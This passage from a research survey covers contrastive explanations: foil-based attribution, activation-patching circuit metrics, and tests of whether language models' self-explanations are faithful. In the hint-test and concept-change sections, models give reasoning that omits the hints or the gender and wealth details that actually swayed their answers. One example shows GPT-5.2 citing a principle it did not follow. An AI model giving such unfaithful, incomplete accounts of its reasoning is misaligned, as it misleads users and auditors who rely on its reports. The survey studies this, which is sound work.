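w(fact) · h − w(foil) · h = u · h, where u = w(fact) − w(foil)

We can think of u as a direction. Any part of h at right angles to it adds equally to both logits, so Jacovi and colleagues discard that part by projecting h onto u:

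projected h = ((u · h) ÷ (u · u)) × u

They then alter something in the input or in h and calculate how much this changes the fact's share of the probability:

effect = p(fact) ÷ (p(fact) + p(foil)) before the change − the same ratio after it

The ratio is the probability in Hitchcock's test, and it depends only on the margin. The projection leaves the margin unchanged, so the effect is the same with or without the projection. The projection shows where in the model the contrast lies, but the foil affects the result through the ratio.

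They applied this measure to a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"), and to one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. Some average effects were:

| What they changed | Fact | Foil | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first sentence contains all the main words of the second | entailment | neutral | 0.433 |
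| The same | entailment | contradiction | 0.006 |
| Whether the second sentence contains a negation | contradiction | entailment | 0.195 |
| The same | contradiction | neutral | 0.051 |
| Names and pronouns | physician | professor | 0.006 |
| The same | physician | nurse | −0.003 |

Natural language inference models were already known to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Jacovi and colleagues showed that models use this cue almost entirely to separate entailment from neutral, and hardly at all to separate it from contradiction. When a model predicts occupations, names and pronouns have tiny effects on average, but the direction of the effect depends on the foil. They count in favour of "physician" when the alternative is "professor" and against it when the alternative is "nurse". Gender had its largest effect, 0.804, on the choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney". In the data,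 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men.

(For shared words and gender, Jacovi and colleagues removed only information that a simple linear classifier could detect in h. An effect near zero therefore shows that the last layer did not use the information, but an earlier layer may have done so.)

MiCE starts from a foil and searches for a comparison input. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing*, trained a second language model to fill gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label. To explain why a classifier labelled a film review positive rather than negative, MiCE blanks out words that influenced the classifier, uses the second model to fill the gaps for the label "negative", and looks for the smallest edit that changes the classifier's output to "negative". That edit serves as the explanation. Running the classifier on the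 edited text confirms that the whole edit changes the output. It doesn't confirm that every word in the edit was needed, and another edit might have worked equally well.

*CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) extends this approach to generated text, where naming one alternative response in advance is seldom practical. The user instead chooses a way of comparing responses, such as whether one contradicts the other or is less desirable. CELL then changes parts of the prompt until the new response differs enough from the original by that standard. It requires only the model's responses, so it also works on models whose internals are secret. The user specifies a contrast class, such as all responses that contradict the original, and learns which member served as the foil only when the search ends.

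### When a method states its contrast and still gets the answer wrong

Naming a foil does not guarantee that the explanation concerns it. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, found this when they studied models that translate speech. An English speaker who says "I am curious" could be a man or a woman, but an Italian translation normally has to choose between "curioso" and "curiosa". To find out which parts of the recording influence the choice, they silenced parts of it and measured how the probabilities changed. They first used the difference that Yin and Neubig had introduced, calculated from probabilities:

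difference score = fall in the target's probability − fall in the foil's probability

Suppose the target has a probability of 0.9 and the foil 0.001, and silencing part of the recording halves both. The target is still 900 times as probable as the foil, so that part had no influence on the choice between them. But the difference score is 0.45 − 0.0005, nearly the same as if we had ignored the foil. Conti and colleagues therefore switched to the ratio that Jacovi and colleagues had used, which gives zero here. The margin between the logits would also give zero, so the problem comes from subtracting probabilities, not from subtraction itself.

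In translations from English to French, heatmaps from the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with heatmaps made without a foil, compared with 0.33 for heatmaps from the ratio. An explanation labeled as showing why the model produced a feminine rather than a masculine word can therefore mostly show why it produced that word at all.

Stating the comparison input doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When Merrick and Taly used only 100 random references for the bicycle model, the hour of the day had an average value of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15, too wide to show whether the effect was positive or negative. For the same question, using the full test set gave an interval from 0.0 to 5.1.

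Shapley values also require mixed inputs, which combine some features of the actual input with some of the reference and can be as unnatural as a photograph with parts blacked out. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one feature is the product of two others, replacing it alone produces an impossible input. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations make the models look fair. Someone who knew exactly which references KernelSHAP used would still be deceived about how the model treats real people.

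### How researchers scored these explanations

The accuracy of a contrastive explanation has to be tested with the same foil. Yin and Neubig instead checked whether their explanations picked out the grammatically relevant words. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" should explain why the model chose "herself" rather than "himself". They tested 12 grammatical patterns and scored each ranking by how high it placed the relevant word, with 1 as the best possible score. On GPT-2, where random rankings scored 0.58, adding a foil raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.64 for the gradient method with a direction and from 0.61 to 0.65 for blanking out words.

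The effect of a foil differed greatly between patterns, which the averages don't show. According to the detailed results in Yin and Neubig's preprint, a foil raised the gradient method's score from 0.47 to 0.79 for the gender of words like "herself", where the relevant word is about three words back. For choices such as "this mouse" rather than "this mice", a foil lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.51. In those cases the relevant word comes just before the prediction, and the standard method tends to highlight that word anyway.

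This is the kind of plausibility test that Jacovi and Goldberg had rejected. Contrastive explanations had no clear advantage when GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, but one would not expect a faithful explanation of a mistake to point reliably to the word that should have prevented it.

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and collected 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. With gradient explanations, they were right 64.0% of the time when there was no foil and 65.6% when there was one. With explanations made by blanking out words, the figures were 63.1% and 64.6%. Adding a foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, the usual threshold for significance. It had a much larger effect on how often students called the blanked-out-word explanations useful,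 which rose from 47% to 65%. This test does use the foil, because the students chose between the same two words that the explanation compared. But it measures whether an explanation helps people predict the model, which an explanation can do without being faithful.

Jacovi and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness for a particular foil. They trained a model on texts with added tokens that distinguished certain labels, so they knew in advance which tokens should matter for which contrast. Their method found the right tokens and the right foils. This is good evidence that the method can detect an obvious contrast, but not that it does equally well with subtler ones. MiCE's main score also uses the foil, since it counts how often an edit produces the label the user named.

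Conti and colleagues criticized earlier work for often testing plausibility, and built a foil into the deletion test. They removed the most important parts of the recording first and recorded two numbers:

- coverage: how often the translation still contained either the target or the foil;
- flip rate: among those cases, how often the target had given way to the foil.

Both are necessary, because removing enough of any recording makes the model replace the target, usually with something unrelated. Removing just 2% of the recording according to the difference score reduced coverage to below 20%, while removing 20% according to the ratio left it above 30%. For feminine words, removing the top 5% according to the ratio changed more than 70% of the remaining cases to masculine. A standard deletion score would probably have ranked the difference score's heatmaps higher, because they highlight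 whatever lowers the target's probability when removed.

For masculine words, the flip rate levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model may use the masculine by default. If so, no part of the recording triggers it, and removing parts cannot produce the feminine. A low flip rate can therefore mean either that the heatmap is wrong or that no part of the input triggered the model's choice.

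Tests without a foil are still in use. In Sun's 2026 thesis, comprehensiveness counts any change in the model's prediction. In the diagnosis model, if ties go to pneumonia, removing the fever changes the prediction to "cold" and removing the cough changes it to "pneumonia". Each counts as one change, even though the foils differ. Recording the new prediction would be enough to distinguish them.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended attribution with a named foil from short test sentences to ordinary benchmarks, including agent tasks with prompts averaging more than 12,000 tokens. They found the first wrong token in a failed answer and explained why the model scored it above a better one. In one case, a small model wrote a comma instead of "and", although the user had forbidden commas. The attribution gave the word "commas" in the instruction no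 weight against the comma, while for a larger model from the same family it gave the word clear weight. To check their attributions, they masked the highest-ranked tokens. Masking about two was enough, on average, to stop the model from choosing the wrong token. This is weaker evidence than a switch to the foil, because the model could have chosen a third token.

Finding a foil was often the hardest part. Tan and colleagues accepted a foil only if substituting it for the wrong token led the model to a correct answer, and if the wrong token's logit was more than 1 higher than the foil's. Between 17% and 41% of failures met their requirements, depending on the benchmark. For errors that build up over several steps, they suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps instead of single tokens.

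## Circuits and the comparison prompts that define them

A circuit explains a model's output in terms of components inside the model, whereas an attribution explains it in terms of the input. These components include attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Researchers usually find and test circuits by activation patching. They copy a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) from a run on one prompt into a run on another and see how the model's answer changes.

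Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome":

1. Choose a similar comparison prompt, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on one of the two prompts and save its activations.
3. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
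4. Measure how far the output has moved, for instance by looking at the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
5. Repeat this for every component of interest.

Patching with the Louvre prompt finds components that process the landmark. Patching with an Italian translation of the original prompt would find components that track the language, because the landmark would be the same in both runs. Patching can only find components that behave differently on the two prompts, even if other components contribute a lot to the answer.

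Researchers call the original prompt "clean" and the comparison prompt "corrupted". Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, give a common formula for the result:

faithfulness = (patched score − corrupted score) ÷ (clean score − corrupted score)

Here the patched run is the comparison run with some clean activations copied in. A result of 0 means the copied activations restored nothing, and 1 means they fully restored the original score. The score can be a logit, a probability or a margin.

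One can also copy in the other direction, from the comparison run into the original run. This tests whether the answer needs a component, rather than whether the component is enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can disagree. If the answer requires two components together, restoring only one does nothing, but disrupting either one spoils the answer. If either component is enough, as with the headline words in Jacovi and Goldberg's news story about Siemens, restoring either one brings back the answer, but disrupting only one does nothing.

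### John, Mary and the bottle of milk

The most studied circuit in a language model concerns sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the small model GPT-2 completes with "Mary". We can see what the comparison prompt does by inventing a model with three components:

- The name component adds 4 to the logit of every name.
- The mention component adds 2 to the logit of every name in the prompt.
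- The repeat component subtracts 3 from the logit of any name that occurs twice.

"Mary" then has a logit of 6 and "John" has 3, a margin of 3. The table lists five comparison prompts from Heimersheim and Nanda, shortened to their names, and the property each one traces. The last two columns give each component's faithfulness in the invented model, using the margin of "Mary" over "John" as the score.

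| Comparison prompt | What it traces | Mention component | Repeat component |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position | 0 | 1 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position | 0 | 1 |
| John and Alice … John | Where the model represents the names | 1 | 0 |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name occurs twice at all | 0 | 1 |
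| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the relevant components | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the comparison prompt gives "Mary" a logit of 3 and "John" 6, so the margin is −3. Restoring the repeat component brings the margin back to 3, so the component scores (3 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3) = 1. In the third row, "John" occurs twice in both prompts, so the repeat component behaves the same in both runs and scores 0. But "Mary" is missing from the comparison prompt, and the mention component accounts for the whole difference. Both rows use the same fact, foil and model.

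Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the heads they detected in GPT-2 depended on the comparison prompt. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads in the circuit, including three "Name Mover" heads that copy a name to the output and four "S-Inhibition" heads that largely determine which name the Name Movers copy. Zhang and Nanda patched every attention head and averaged the results over 500 prompts. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three Name Movers. When they replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they detected all three Name Movers and none of the S-Inhibition heads. Someone who used only one of these comparison prompts would have missed much of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several.

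### Why "rather than John"?

The margin of "Mary" over "John", which these papers call the logit difference, makes "John" the foil. Zhang and Nanda recommend it because it excludes components they don't want to find, such as a hypothetical attention head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head would be important, since without it the model might not produce a name, but they argue that it doesn't belong in this circuit. Its effect cancels out of the logit difference because it raises both names' logits by the same amount.

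The name component in the invented model is such a head. Suppose that "the" has a logit of 3, which no component affects, and that we switch off one component at a time by setting its output to zero:

| Component switched off | Mary minus John | Mary minus Alice | Mary minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Name | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Mention | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The repeat component explains why the model chose "Mary" rather than "John", and the mention component explains why it chose "Mary" rather than "Alice". Only the name component is essential for choosing "Mary" rather than "the". A researcher who reported the repeat component as "the circuit for answering Mary" would be right only for the comparison with "John".

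The alternative is to score the probability of "Mary", which mixes all the foils together. Zhang and Nanda found that this can also miss heads that work against the right answer. GPT-2 has two such heads. In the comparison run, with "Mary" in place of the second "John", the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Scoring by probability detected only one of the two heads, while scoring by logit difference detected both.

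The margin between the "Mary" and "John" logits can rise because "Mary" gains or because "John" loses. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can lower the "John" logit merely by damaging the model. If the comparison prompt makes "John" very probable, general damage will make it less probable, and the damaged component will seem to favour "Mary". They therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

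### The circuit that scored 87%

The concern that circuit scores depend on such choices became prominent with *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). (This is Joseph Miller, not the author of the survey on explanation.) The paper re-examined the circuit found by Wang and colleagues, who had tested it by keeping its activations and replacing all others with their averages over prompts containing three unrelated names. In this test, the model retained 87% of its original margin of "Mary" over "John".

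Miller and colleagues varied the test and obtained scores above 100% and below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means that it favours "John". Several changes mattered:

- Replacing individual connections between components, and not whole components, raised the score substantially.
- Replacing activations at every position in the text, and not just at those outside the circuit, lowered it.
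- Using activations from a single comparison prompt instead of an average also tended to lower it.
- Averaging over more comparison prompts raised it.

The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with individual connections and specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. Even with a fixed method, scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

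Only some of this comes from the choice of contrast. Miller and colleagues also got higher scores by calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first. This changes the method of combining results, but not the comparison prompts or the foil.

Their second experiment isolates the comparison input better. They used a tiny model compiled from a known program, so they knew how it worked. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries information that the model uses only to tell positions apart. Positions are the same in every text, so copying this connection's activation from another text changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero instead destroys the information, so the connection has to be included.

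Earlier researchers treated the zero-based circuit as the correct answer when they tested three circuit-finding algorithms that rely on copying from other texts. All three seemed to miss part of it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, then compared all three with the circuit that is correct under copying. Each algorithm recovered that circuit perfectly. Both circuits were correct for their own comparison, so the earlier mismatch was not a measurement error.

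Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers should set activations to zero if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and use averages if they take that decision for granted. The choice of foil also matters. In the invented model, setting the name component to zero still leaves the margin over "John" at 3. In a real model, the effect might show up indirectly if other heads depended on that component, but a component that only raised all names equally would stay hidden unless the foil were a word such as "the".

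Later researchers have accepted the point about comparison prompts. Senthil Kumar (2026) states in *Circuit Condensation* that a behaviour "is specified by paired inputs rather than labels", and Wong and colleagues write that the comparison prompt "essentially defines the task". They studied multiple-choice questions with two kinds of comparison prompt, one that changed the letter of the correct option and one that moved its text. Their score was the logit of the original answer alone, with no foil. They copied the model's internal state at the end of each option into the option with the same letter. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this restored 94% of the score when the prompt changed the letter and 18% when it moved the text. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 72% and 91%.

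### Do circuits carry over?

The best evidence against the idea that every comparison input has its own circuit comes from *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that process proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small differences. Pomerants and colleagues hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to predict it, which it could do using the other copy.

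They built comparison inputs by corrupting that other copy in one of four ways: replacing each amino acid with its closest biochemical relative, replacing half of the amino acids with very dissimilar ones, shuffling the segment, or masking it completely. For each method, they found a circuit in the model ESM-3 that reached 85% faithfulness, then scored that circuit using the other three methods.

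Replacing amino acids with close relatives gave the smallest circuits, and the larger circuits mostly contained them. All the circuits kept comparable faithfulness when scored with comparison inputs other than the ones used to find them. Pomerants and colleagues then looked at individual neurons, the smallest units in an MLP block. Of the neurons they found using close relatives, 83% turned up again when they used shuffling. They concluded that the comparison input affected how compact a circuit was more than it affected the underlying mechanism.

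This is a demanding test because a masked segment looks nothing like a segment of plausible substitutes. If circuits depended on every detail of the comparison input, these four should have differed. Those who hold that faithfulness is relative therefore cannot assume that every new comparison input raises a new question.

However, Pomerants and colleagues designed all four methods to show how the model behaves when there is no repeat, so the methods represent the same alternative. A comparison input that kept most of the repeat and changed only the amino acid opposite the gap would instead test how the model determines which amino acid to copy. The first two rows of Zhang and Nanda's experiment differed in a similar way, because one changed which name the sentence repeated and the other changed the names available. Pomerants and colleagues also scored every test by the log-probability of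 the correct amino acid, so every test had the same mixture of foils.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a further reason not to infer different mechanisms from different circuits. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the words in the prompts were. The model had to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". From each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, 75 in total. The circuits contained different connections, yet connections found for only one band also helped on the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. Repeated extractions from the same band also differed, so some of the variation came from the extraction process.

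A null result of this kind is informative only if the test could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and their procedure detected separate mechanisms. They also found that keeping all of each selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, could inflate a circuit's accuracy by 85 percentage points. Pomerants and colleagues' transfer test kept whole components, which makes it easier to pass, though this is less of a problem for their neuron result.

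A circuit may also carry over because it is too general. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five models, using 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition and the John and Mary task. They called a circuit consistent if the same parts recurred across examples, and specific if removing it lowered performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit did.

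| Parts of the circuit | Share of an example's circuit that recurs across the task | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

A second search method gave 5.4 and 26.8 points in the last column. Circuits made of large components were thus nearly the same across examples, but also across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani removed components by setting them to zero, which destroys general computation along with anything specific, but using averages led to the same conclusions. A large component may carry the difference between "Mary" and "John" and also perform computation that every task needs, and removing it removes both. If a circuit made of large components passes a test with a new comparison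 prompt, it may do so because it contains much of what the model needs for any task.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) found that some changes of contrast affected the results much more than others. The prompts contained 200 symbols, some B and some C, and the score was the margin between two answer words, neither of which was correct. The researchers chose attention heads in Pythia-410M that carried the effect of changing the number of Bs from 50 to 150. They then measured how well patching these heads reproduced the effect in new cases, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than not patching. With other numbers of Bs, the same heads averaged between 0.69 and 0.87. With a different order of the symbols, results for sets of eight heads ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. The researchers had not intended order to be part of the contrast, but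 for some pairs of orderings it determined whether patching the heads reproduced the effect.

### How to read a circuit claim

A circuit found using one kind of comparison prompt and one margin is a circuit for choosing P rather than Q, relative to those prompts. In GPT-2, for example, the circuit is for choosing the name that occurs once rather than the name that occurs twice, given that a name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda also limit what patching can show to the prompts used.

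Researchers can leave the details of the comparison prompt out of a circuit's description if the circuit still works with other prompts that remove the same information. Pomerants and colleagues showed this for proteins, so they can describe theirs as a circuit for using a repeat, regardless of how the repeat is disrupted. To leave out "rather than Q" as well, researchers would have to score the circuit against other foils. In the John and Mary case, these would include a name that isn't in the sentence and a word that isn't a name. To call it the circuit for a task, they would also have to show that removing it damages that task more than unrelated ones. Most of Li and Subramani's component circuits failed this test.

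## Language models' explanations of their own answers

Unlike a heatmap or a circuit, a self-explanation is a statement, so it can name its own foil, as in "I chose flu rather than a cold because of the fever". Language models seldom volunteer this. In a pilot for *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi had three models choose among several candidates. They said what a rejected candidate lacked in 20.8% of cases if nobody asked, and in 72.5% if Rastogi asked directly. (Models also differ from people in how they guess which foil a questioner has in mind, according to *Why Someone Asked "Why"*.)

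Testers therefore have to supply the contrast. They choose what to change in the prompt and which changes in the answer to count:

| Test | What the tester compares | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The prompt with and without a hint | The answer the model gave without the hint |
| Concept change | The question with one detail changed or removed | None, since any shift between answers counts |
| Prediction | The question and similar questions | The other answer, if there are only two |
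| Self-written counterfactual | The input and the model's own edited version of it | The other label |
| Missing fact | A rejected candidate's profile with and without the fact it supposedly lacked | That candidate |

### Hint tests

Hint tests go back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer that a supposed expert had suggested. As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts, the cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. The usual procedure is now:

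1. Ask the model a question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user.

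To pass the test, an explanation must account for why the model gave the hinted answer rather than the one it gave without the hint. The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the hint is the only correct explanation. But nobody asks the model why its answer changed. It sees only the prompt with the hint, has no record of what it would otherwise have answered, and explains why its answer fits the question in the prompt.

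An invented example shows how much the choice of contrast case matters. A question has three possible answers. General knowledge gives A a logit of 3, a clue in the question adds 2 to B's logit, and a hint adds another 2.

| Prompt | A | B | C | B minus A | B minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue and hint | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Clue only | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Hint only | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

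The model answers B and gives the clue as its reason. This explanation fails the hint test because it leaves out the hint. But removing the clue reduces B's lead over either A or C by exactly as much as removing the hint does, so the explanation is accurate when the contrast case is a prompt without the clue.

So if a model fails, we learn that its explanation omitted something that made a difference in the tester's comparison, but not whether the reason it gave was false, because a model that invented a clue to justify the hinted answer would fail in the same way. If it passes, we learn that it reported the hint, but the test does not check anything else it said.

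Testers also have to make sure the hint caused the switch. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and every hint points to a wrong answer, so the foil is always the correct answer. Because the questions are open-ended, the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

### Is an omitted hint unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They gave three small models three kinds of hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the chains of thought were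 unfaithful in every setting. They then ran three more experiments.

The first applied two other tests to the chains of thought that had failed. One test replaces the reasoning with three dots, and the reasoning counts as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings more than 20% passed, and in one setting 60% did. The other trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, and the reasoning counts as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer the model gives without reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable cases passed for every task and hint.

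These results don't contradict the hint test, because the comparisons are different. The first test compares the same prompt with and without the reasoning, and the second compares the model with a version that has forgotten a step. Reasoning can influence the answer without mentioning the hint. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that two faithfulness metrics for self-explanations could disagree substantially, and that this affected which explanations were selected as examples for later prompts.

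In the second experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question. They estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would also mention it. With the professor's opinion as the hint and *k* = 16, this chance was close to 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with *k* as a sign that the explanations are incomplete, since a model that can mention the hint has presumably not hidden it.

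This is weak evidence. Sampling more responses doesn't give any single response more room. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses would have a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries, but a user normally sees one response. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions occurred at random, the chance should have risen for all three kinds of hint, whereas it stayed almost flat for metadata and black squares. But it would also look almost flat if mentions were random and very rare. At one mention per thousand responses, the chance after 16 tries is still only 1.6%. Also, only 36% of the mentions their automatic judge detected were real, and false detections accumulate over repeated tries. They repeated the first experiment on stricter data to rule out this problem, but did not repeat the second.

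The third experiment is the most informative. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. "Old reasoning" is what the model wrote without the hint, and "new reasoning" is what it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it:

direct effect = probability of hinted answer (hinted prompt, old reasoning) − probability of hinted answer (plain prompt, old reasoning)

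indirect effect = probability of hinted answer (plain prompt, new reasoning) − probability of hinted answer (plain prompt, old reasoning)

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three models on all three tasks. The new reasoning therefore pushed the model towards the hinted answer even in a prompt without a hint, so it did more than justify an answer the model had already chosen.

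But reasoning can have this effect by making a one-sided case for the hinted answer. The text then explains why the model answered B with this reasoning when it answered A with the old reasoning. It doesn't explain why the model wrote this reasoning rather than what it would have written without the hint, because it leaves out the hint. So both sides in the dispute can be right about the same chain of thought.

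Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a hint test measures whether a model reports a known intervention, which seems correct. But omitting the hint may still be harmful. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also calls this omission incompleteness, but treats it as a type of unfaithfulness. Whether the omission misleads anyone depends on the question. A student who wants to know why B is a better answer than C may lose little, but the explanation doesn't tell an auditor whether users can sway the model by stating an opinion.

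### Changing one concept at a time

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed details already in the question instead of adding a hint. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills but never gender. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

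To turn this into a score, they calculate two numbers for each concept in a question, such as the candidates' ages:

effect = average, over alternative values, of the distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after the change

mention rate = how often the model's explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across concepts. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.)

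Another language model, GPT-4o, chooses the alternatives. It lists the concepts in a question and their current values, proposes other plausible values, and rewrites the question. For questions about social bias, Matton and colleagues told it to swap the details of the two people described, and also made versions with the detail removed. For medical questions, they only removed details, because it is hard to say what a small change in a test result should mean.

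On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The 90% intervals overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the order is uncertain. On medical questions the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. These are lower, but they measure something different, since the comparison there is only between having a piece of information and not having it.

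One case shows how much depends on the alternative. A rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. Who is generally incompetent? All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. The researchers then changed the information about wealth in two ways:

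- When they removed it, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had made them decline to choose, which Matton and colleagues attribute to safety training.
- When they swapped it, so that the rich man asked for help, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose that man. This reveals a bias, though against the rich man.

Both edits show that the explanation left out wealth, but wealth had a different effect in each comparison, which a single average would hide. The score is also the same whichever foil is chosen, because the distance counts any movement of probability between the three possible answers. Someone who wants to know why the model answered "undetermined" rather than naming the man who asked for help has to look at the individual answers. A high score therefore shows that a model tends to mention the concepts that matter most for the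 tester's edits, but not that it correctly describes the effects of those concepts.

### Predicting what the model will do next

An explanation can also be tested by what it lets people predict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The observers in their study are five other language models. Each sees a question, the tested model's answer and a second question, and predicts the answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

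normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%.

They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven data sets. The tasks included judging whether a patient had heart disease and whether an employee would leave. The second question in each pair came from the same data set as the first and differed from it in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped observers make predictions, with gains from 11% to 37%. But depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them.

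In one of the misleading cases, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. With the genders swapped, the principle still implies continuing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The stated principle is therefore wrong about why GPT-5.2 continued in the original case but swerved in the swapped one. It might still correctly explain the choice to continue when the contrast is a different case, such as one where all eight people are women.

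Mayne and colleagues chose nearby questions because observers need to know what else the model believes if the second question is too different. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the next question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. The explanation is of little use to an observer who doesn't know what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. They also avoided changing only one feature at a time, since this can miss combinations of features.

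A gain does not show that an explanation reports the model's own process, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Across the five families, gains were 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. But most of the gain came from reasons that another model could give without access to the model being explained.

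All the tasks had two possible answers, so there was only one possible foil, and the tests couldn't detect explanations that work for one foil and fail for another. Suppose the diagnosis model could answer only "flu" or "cold", and it explained its answer for the patient with all three symptoms by saying "because of the fever". An observer would correctly expect the diagnosis to change without the fever and to stay the same without the cough. But if "pneumonia" is also a possible answer and wins ties, the model answers "pneumonia" for the patient without a cough, and the same explanation misleads the observer.

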